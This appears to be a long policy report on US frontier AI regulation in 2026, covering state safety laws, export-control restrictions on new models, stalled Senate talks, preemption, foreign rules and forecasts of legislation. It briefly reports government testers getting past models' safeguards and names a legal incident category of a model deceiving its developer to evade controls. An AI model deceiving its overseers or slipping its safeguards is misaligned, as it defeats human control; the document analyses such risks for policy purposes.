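None of these laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. A large developer sets its own limits in a safety framework, which it must publish. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. In California, breaking the framework is itself a violation. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model for biological risk and skips one, the state can seek a penalty even if nobody is harmed.

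*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can comply by promising little. The penalties are also small. A $3 million penalty equals about half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, although a state could seek a penalty for each of several violations on the same day.

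The definition of a critical incident leaves another gap, because most of its categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a law of this kind would probably have required a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in that way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the House draft of June 2026 would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it also left out deception. The state laws do cover unreleased models in another way, by requiring large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

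Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first count as large developers, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Under the House bills, auditors would also judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough.

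Stricter versions of these laws failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine frontier AI frameworks and finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept the shutdown requirement. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, and California's gained a similar requirement in July 2025, but both bills lost it before becoming law. The Illinois audit requirement therefore shows that legislators can sometimes pass a provision that industry has defeated in other states. Virginia was more cautious. It dropped a plan to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and ordered a study of them.

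OpenAI supports the common template and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for the country. This works well for requirements to publish information, which take little extra work to extend to other states. A state that tried to stop a release would face much more resistance, because its decision could affect customers everywhere.

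The main sponsors of these laws do not think the laws are enough. On September 3, 2026, they called on frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", a voluntary slowdown that third parties could verify, as a stopgap. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they argue that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because the technology is likely to move faster than governments can.

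### How Washington held back models without a new law

In June 2026 the Trump administration twice restricted access to new models, although its own executive order had just made government testing voluntary.

On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected users. On June 12, the government directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

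The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the restrictions. Officials had reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the episode a "misunderstanding" and said the directive had not specified any security concern. The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

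The authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports on national security grounds. The department's regulations can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A rule about foreigners could therefore shut down an American product at home, because a company that cannot quickly check the citizenship of millions of users has little choice but to cut everyone off.

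This power is quick to use, but it has few of the protections in the House and Senate proposals. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most ordinary rules on court review of agencies, so a developer would struggle to challenge one except on constitutional grounds. The act does not require a dangerous-capability test, a published standard or a decision within 45 days. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". AISI had also got past other companies' safeguards, so the reported reason for the directive would have applied to those companies too.

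Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Only a small group of partners got the model at first. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

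The government asked OpenAI for the restriction without issuing a directive. But Anthropic's models were still offline that day, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business. Approving customers individually is stricter than anything in the main testing bills, which would let a developer sell a model to anyone once it was cleared or if no order was in force.

The government can therefore control model releases without passing a statute, but it is less certain that this would work against a real catastrophe. The public had already had Fable for three days when the government acted. Export rules also generally do not cover technology that anyone can already download, so they would be least useful for open-weight models. Developers also have no rule to follow in advance when the power depends on an official's judgement. CSIS notes that after Mythos, Kevin Hassett,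 the director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order under which models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The voluntary order that Trump signed in June contained no such requirement, and officials were improvising one within two weeks.

### The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks

The Senate came closest to a bipartisan bill in September 2026. Two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text, but Reuters obtained the main terms from two Senate aides and others close to the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

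The bill would apply only to the most advanced models. It would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The effect of this duty depends on who can enforce it. If victims can sue, it works much like existing negligence law with a clearer standard. If only the government can sue, it works more like a regulation, and a president could decline to enforce it.

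The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. This is closer to the House's FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's draft, which would require officials to persuade a judge before blocking a release. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

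Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill gained momentum and then ran into disagreement within three weeks. Cruz had cancelled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By the next day, the negotiators again disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year.

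On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". On September 29, Cruz confirmed that the committee would not act before the election and said, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to come in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

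Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day. The talks were already failing, so the accord did not cause the stall. But it gave Republicans who disliked regulation an alternative to cite, and it did not require agreement on who would run the tests.

Democrats then won both chambers. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, the AI LEAD Act and the Energy Department testing bill, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The coming change of control gives Democrats a reason to wait for a stronger bill and Republicans a reason to settle while they still control the agenda.

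Democratic control will not be enough to pass a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which Smith takes as a sign that investors expected a change. The loss could also make some legislators more cautious.

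### Why preemption keeps deciding the outcome

The administration and many companies want one national rule to replace the state laws. Supporters of strict regulation don't want to trade existing state laws for federal duties that might be weaker. A bill that preempts state laws tends to lose Democratic support, but Republicans have little reason to back a bill that leaves those laws in place.

Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws while offering almost nothing in return. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a budget bill, then shortened it to five years to seek a compromise. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

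The White House then tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the government has to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Without a federal law on frontier AI, a conflict with a statute is hard to show. In August 2026 KPMG could not yet tell whether the administration would challenge any of the three frontier laws.

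In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt "cumbersome" state laws. By June it was reportedly considering a deal in which technology companies would back a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption of state AI laws. *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that the companies should refuse because the online safety bills are unconstitutional. The companies' concessions in such a deal would be unrelated to catastrophic risk.

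The draft Great American AI Act offered a more direct exchange. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models, and large developers would face federal reporting duties and audits. Members of both parties backed the draft. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A safety group also complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

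The draft shows how hard it is to write a limited preemption clause. It would have overridden state laws aimed at a model's "development", meaning what a developer does before deployment, and left alone laws on how companies offer or use AI. A state rule about what a chatbot may say to children would probably have survived. But if a company could obey that rule only by retraining its model, the company could have argued that the state was regulating development. The three frontier laws would have been the most vulnerable to preemption, since they deal mainly with development.

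The draft gave large developers up to a year to hire their first auditor. If preemption had begun on the day the bill became law, the state duties would have ended before the federal audits started. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

The state laws already contain something like this, since a developer can satisfy some of their requirements by complying with a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A strong federal law could therefore spare companies duplicate work without preempting state laws. It would not protect them from whatever the states pass next, and that protection is a large part of what they want.

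The September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws. That provision helped stall the bill, as did disagreements over testing and how strong the bill should be. In October, after critics attacked Anthropic's draft bill, the company promised to rewrite the wording on state law. A narrower bill that only gave CAISI money and a permanent legal basis might avoid the dispute over state law, but it would not require developers to do anything.

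### What polls show about support for regulation

Americans favour AI regulation when pollsters ask about it in general terms. When Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, offered people two positions in the spring of 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly as a result, and 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

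In a survey published that April, the Pew Research Center asked whether respondents were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of the respondents, 58% said "not far enough" and 21% said "too far." The gap is smaller than in Gallup's survey, perhaps because Pew's question also presented overregulation as a danger.

Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither question mentioned China, which is central to the administration's case against slowing down. The questions also combine measures that legislators have to consider separately. Someone who wants "rules on AI safety" may support testing and reject a pause, or want lawsuits and distrust a new agency. Broad support makes it risky for politicians to oppose all regulation, but it does little to show which of the four options they should adopt. It also does not show how much people care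 about the issue, and Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign.

### Compulsory rules in Europe and China

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under these rules but none of the three state laws.

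CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. For example, the rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Under the code, they are expected to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model, normally by the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still obey the Act.

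The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest single penalty in New York or Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

Even so, a developer does not need permission to release a model in Europe. The Act relies mostly on the developer's own evaluation, though officials can later demand information and run their own tests. It applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it probably doesn't cover internal prototypes.

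China requires approval before public release. Since August 2023, companies offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company tests its model against a detailed standard. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Officials review the results and try the model themselves.

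The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It could handle so many partly because the companies did most of the testing. CAISI could save staff time in the same way, but it would then rely on developers to find their own models' hidden abilities.

The Chinese assessment tests mainly for prohibited political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. Internal research is exempt. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 covers weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. China's experience shows that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for approval without ending the industry, but it provides much less evidence about whether officials can detect catastrophic capabilities.

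The EU and China both had a head start in legal authority. European legislators were already negotiating a general AI law when ChatGPT appeared, and they added duties for general-purpose models to it. China extended its existing controls on online information. The closest authority the United States had in June 2026 was export controls, which it used even though they weren't designed for testing chatbots.

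### How the four options score on tractability

The scores below describe the position in early December 2026. "High" means an option could go ahead now on that criterion, "medium" means part of it could, and "low" means something essential is missing. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading.

The scores in the table are for a joint slowdown by several developers, an SEC-style regulator with compulsory membership, liability combined with compulsory insurance, and a testing law that lets officials delay a release. Weaker versions, such as a pause by one company or a law that only makes lawsuits easier, would score higher.

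| Test | Voluntary slowdown | SEC-style regulator | Liability and compulsory insurance | Mandatory pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Medium: companies may pause separately, but a joint pause risks antitrust claims | Low: only Congress can make membership compulsory | Medium: courts already hear injury claims, but an insurance duty needs a statute | Low: export controls can stop access, but no law compels testing |
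| Political support | Low: the administration rejects a pause | Medium: the Treasury secretary helped develop a plan, but the draft order stalled | Medium: liability bills have sponsors in both parties, but insurance has little backing | Medium: both parties have testing bills, but they disagree about testers and state laws |
| Technical readiness | Low: developers have not agreed on what to limit or how to verify it | Medium: inspectors can check records and conduct, but AI auditing lacks settled standards | Low: insurers cannot price a catastrophe or tell careful developers from careless ones | Medium: tests can reveal cyber and biological abilities but cannot rule them out |
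| Administrative capacity | Medium: companies can run a pause, but nobody is ready to police a joint one | Low: the agency and the industry body do not exist | Low: courts exist, but insurers offer far too little cover | Low: CAISI has $10 million a year and too few specialists |
| Company cooperation | Low: each developer gains by continuing while the others wait | Medium: chief executives praised a body that would start as voluntary, but differ over its powers | Medium: lawsuits need no consent, but insurers need access to developers' systems | High: five leading developers already have testing agreements with CAISI |

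## Forecasting which option will be adopted

The tractability scores describe the obstacles each option faces today, not the probability that Congress, a state or the companies will overcome them by a given date, such as the end of 2028. Forecasters have estimated probabilities for parts of that question, but their estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded and which past events they use for comparison.

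### From a question to a score

A forecast needs a question that people can later settle. "Will Congress pass a law by December 31, 2028, that requires outside testing of frontier models before release?" is much better than "Will the United States regulate AI?", which people could argue about indefinitely. The more specific question still needs a rule for unclear cases, such as a law that exempts most developers.

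The forecaster then looks for a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law under their own names, so the introduction of a bill is weak evidence that its policy will be adopted. The starting estimate should be higher than 2% for a policy that is proposed in several bills and might also pass as part of a larger one.

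The forecaster then adjusts for current conditions, which is easiest with odds. Suppose a forecaster gives a testing law a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Then the Senate majority leader joins the negotiations, which the forecaster thinks is three times as common for bills that pass as for bills that fail. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the talks then run into trouble, and trouble of that kind is three times as common for bills that fail, the forecast returns to 10%. In September 2026, reports of momentum in the Senate talks and reports of renewed disagreement came within about a day of each other, so updating on only one of them would have left a forecast much too high or too low.

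The last step is to score the forecast, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a law and 0 for no law. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 17% scores 0.69 if the law passes and 0.03 if it does not. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 17% chance do happen. Over many questions, though, about 17% of the events that a good forecaster rates at 17% should occur.

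Few long-range forecasts about AI have been scored against outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters, who have proven records on earlier questions, did about as well as subject specialists, so the results give no strong reason to trust either group more on AI policy.

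### How wording changes the answer

Each of these questions could appear under the headline "Will America restrict dangerous AI in 2026?"

| Question | Answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will the federal government restrict access to a frontier model? | Yes, on June 12 |
| Will it order a developer not to release a model? | No; OpenAI limited a release at its request |
| Will Congress require testing before release? | No |
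| Will a state require outside audits of frontier developers? | Yes, Illinois, starting in 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a question like the second one. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

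Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not meet the survey question's criteria because Anthropic had already released the models. If officials had issued it a week earlier, it might have settled the question. The institute said it would watch whether the government's dealings with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 met the criteria. That case is also hard to judge, because the government made a request and OpenAI agreed to it.

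Panel members who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to the powers the European Commission would gain in August. Those who expected a later restriction thought that companies' own restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

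The 50% forecast is weak evidence about whether Congress will require testing. A single order restricting one model, under any legal power in any of the three jurisdictions, would be enough to make the forecast come true. Congress could also pass a testing law under which officials never restrict anything.

Even specialists can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. One question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the report treated their answers as probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to hold a view whatever happens isn't giving that view a 30% chance of being right.

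Opinion surveys can be misread in a similar way. The think tank CFR (2026) surveyed 350 experts, and 75% of them expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over governments by 2035. That figure is the share of experts who expect this, not the probability that it will happen, and those experts might all be only slightly confident.

### What a major incident would change

The chance of a new law depends a great deal on whether something goes badly wrong first. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the two cases separately. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a major AI incident by the end of 2028. If it happens, Congress has a 35% chance of passing a testing law by then, and if it does not, the chance is 5%. The overall probability is

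0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17

or 17%. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows which of them matter most. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of an incident raises the result by three points. Adding ten to the chance of a law after an incident raises it by four. Adding ten to the chance of a law without an incident raises it by six, because the quiet case is still the more likely one. A forecaster who thinks only about disasters and neglects ordinary politics could therefore go badly wrong.

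The LEAP survey suggests a figure lower than 40% for a very serious incident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event occurred by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly 16% by 2031, although multiplying medians is only an approximation. Using 16% instead of 40% lowers the chance of a testing law in the example to about 10%.

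However, Congress may act before there are 50 deaths. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody but prompted several bills. A forecaster who counted incidents of that size would have to assign a much higher probability to an incident and a lower probability to a law following each one.

Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on forecasts of policy. The median LEAP expert gives a 10% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Some panel members doubted that a disaster would reach that scale because they expected smaller ones to lead to protective rules first. If Congress usually fails to act after smaller disasters, their estimates are too low.

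### Laws that followed disasters

American history is some guide to how lawmakers respond. Congress passed each of the laws below after a disaster or scandal exposed a gap in existing rules.

| Event | Law | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, October 1929 | Securities Act, May 1933; Securities Exchange Act, June 1934 | 3 years 7 months; 4 years 7 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, autumn 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | About 8 months |
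| Thalidomide, withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, October 1962 | Almost 11 months |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | About 8 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |

The securities laws took longest mainly because they had to wait for a change of government. Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933 with large Democratic majorities, and signed the first of these laws less than three months later. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump's term lasts until January 2029.

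Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed about 100 people. The law had not required its maker to test it for safety. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stalled in Congress since 1933, and the deaths revived it. The final law required companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. They could start selling the drug after 60 days unless officials objected.

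Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to clear it for sale because the evidence of safety was inadequate. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but opponents had weakened the resulting bill. Then, in July 1962, newspapers reported Kelsey's story. The near miss at home and the disaster abroad were enough for Congress to strengthen the bill and pass it within three months. The law required new drugs to have the agency's approval and evidence that they worked.

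Congress had also argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Sarbanes-Oxley had a shorter history, but the Senate made slow progress on it until a second scandal in June 2002, when the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The president signed the law five weeks later.

Each law dealt with the failure the event made most visible. Drug poisonings led to checks before sale, accounting fraud to stricter audits, and an oil spill to stricter liability and requirements that operators prove they could pay. The kind of AI incident that occurs may therefore influence which option Congress chooses. A biological attack would make legislators ask why nobody had tested the model, while a long power failure might make them ask who would compensate the victims. LEAP's members most often expected a major harm to come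 from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Other disasters produced no comparable law:

- The Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a far larger spill than the *Exxon Valdez*. The House passed a drilling bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department tightened its rules under powers it already had.
- In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate the following April and needed 60.
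- In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files, but did not pass a general law on data security.
- In February 2023 a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. A rail safety bill with sponsors from both parties never reached a vote of the full Senate before that Congress ended.

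The gun bill is a discouraging precedent for advocates of AI regulation, who also have broad public support and need 60 Senate votes. The response to Deepwater Horizon resembles the events of June 2026, when the executive branch used existing powers while Congress debated.

A list of only successes gives a misleading base rate. In the worked example above, the chance of a testing law after an incident was only 35%. But if a testing law passes, there is an 82% chance that an incident came first, because the case with an incident contributes 14 of the 17 percentage points in the overall chance of a law. A historian who studied only the laws that passed might therefore wrongly conclude that incidents usually produce laws.

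The nine cases here also don't establish a base rate of five in nine, because all of them are famous. To estimate a base rate, a researcher would first choose cases by a fixed rule, such as every American industrial accident since 1930 with at least ten deaths, and then check which ones led to a law within two years. The result would still depend on what counts as a comparable law. For example, a researcher who accepted free credit freezes as a response to the Equifax breach would find many more successes.

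By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure, and even the fastest law in the table took eight months from the event itself. The absence of a law so far is therefore only weak evidence that the incident will not lead to one.

### RAND's Delphi study and events since

RAND, a policy research organisation, asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy which legal and policy measures were promising (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). In this Delphi study, conducted in January and February 2025, the experts assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

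The experts were not very hopeful about any of the policy categories. They considered most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising. They found the stricter categories the least promising, including mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They saw little chance of comprehensive federal action in the next five to ten years.

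ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary of the RAND study, gives average effectiveness scores of 3.3 for influencing developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. The scores warrant caution because the summary does not state the scale and reports 16 experts, while RAND reports 24. The order is plausible, since terrorists have little reason to fear audits or lawsuits.

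The forecast about Congress has held up so far. In mid-September 2026, at the height of public alarm, John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill in the Senate, Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none had a timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold found only a few senators still trying to act before the elections. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House also fits the experts' ranking.

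The experts' doubts about compulsory measures in general look less sound. Illinois made audits compulsory for large frontier developers. The federal government restricted one developer's models by directive and persuaded another to limit a release, though the experts had rated such action against particular companies among the least promising. They answered in the first weeks of an administration that opposed regulation, more than a year before Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in. But they did expect progress from the states, and emergency directives fall far short of comprehensive regulation.

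A low rating in the study is also not a forecast that a measure won't be adopted, because the ratings combined feasibility with whether the experts thought the measure would help. Events since have tested only feasibility. The five-to-ten-year period runs until at least early 2030, so even the forecast about Congress could still prove wrong.

### Two small forecasting workshops

The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop in 2023 to find policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and AI specialists, but on average only five or six answered each question. Metaculus reported the median answers and warned that they had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information or different participants could easily change them.

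The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. Participants then identified developments that might lead to each and estimated how policies would change the odds. In one comparison of hardware policies, the median estimate of the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the AI frontier in 2030 was 51% in one case and 68% in the other. With five or six forecasters, one or two people changing their minds could produce a gap of that size.

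One of the scenarios follows the pattern of the disaster laws. Terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that bans very large training runs. The scenario assumes that China is at least five years behind, but in 2026 its models are much closer than that, so a treaty would be harder to negotiate. The participants offered the scenario as an illustration, not a prediction.

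The second workshop was about whether the government would go beyond regulation and run the leading project itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour session with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They considered the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming someone develops it in the United States by 2035. They gave a median probability of 34% that the government would both decide when to start and stop building that system and acquire the finished model.

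The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion changed few people's estimates. The most likely form was a government-led consortium (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%), a government laboratory (4%), nationalising a company partway through the work (4%) and compelling a company by law to build the system (3%).

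None of the four options would count towards the workshop's 34% forecast. A law that let the president stop a training run for safety reasons would not count either, unless the government also acquired the model. The forecast is about an alternative to ordinary regulation, and the participants thought the government would probably prefer less coercive forms of that alternative.

Before making their predictions, the forecasters saw data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five groups. The government had led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects and 78% of megaprojects. Advanced AI could belong in any of these groups, so the starting estimate for government leadership could be anywhere from 23% to 78%, depending on the group chosen. The choice of comparison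 also matters for the disaster laws. AI looks more like medicine if the main concern is a dangerous product, and more like guns or data security if the main concern is the difficulty of getting 60 votes in the Senate.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 27 cents suggests a probability of about 27%, if enough people are trading to correct mistakes.

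A Polymarket contract on whether an AI safety bill would become federal law by the end of 2026 cost 27 cents on April 25 (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, 2026). By May 30 the price was 13 cents, with only about $99,000 traded since the previous November (Miller, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, 2026). A similar contract on Kalshi, another exchange, implied a 17% chance in early June, with about $7,100 traded in all (ClearMarket, *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, 2026).

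These markets were so small that their prices were only rough estimates. Orrery counted about $12,500 in open orders and no trades in the previous day, so one moderately large bet could have moved the price. The prices also predate the Hugging Face break-in, the failed Senate talks and the elections. By early December, with less than a month left and no Senate committee vote on the main safety bill, the chance should have been well below 13%, unless a larger year-end bill contained a qualifying clause.

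The wording of the Polymarket contract makes such a clause easier to imagine, because the contract would pay out for a law that forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how developers train them, bans certain uses or requires human oversight. A law that banned AI companions for children, or a clause in the defence bill that required human control of a weapon, could arguably qualify. A law that made developers buy insurance or publish test results probably would not. A trader betting on a payout could therefore win even if Congress adopted none of the four options, or lose even if it adopted one.

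A play-money prediction market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, stood at 38% in November 2025. It would have resolved yes even for a law that only penalised states for regulating AI, or one that overrode only some kinds of AI rules, so the 38% can't be read as the probability that Congress would override the state laws on frontier models.

### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

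Forecasts could determine when regulators act, rather than predict what they will do. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting systems inside the leading developers. These "evaluators" could read, but not change, the developers' code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer continued as planned.

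If the probability passed a set level, the developer would have to pause. People would then audit its work, and the developer could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period. The slowdown would have a clear beginning and end, which the companies' own proposals lack, and it could begin before a model showed a dangerous capability in a test.

Each forecast would need to be as precise as a market contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 through its general programming interface before June 1, 2028, without stronger biological safeguards. The forecast event is a biological incident anywhere in the world that kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

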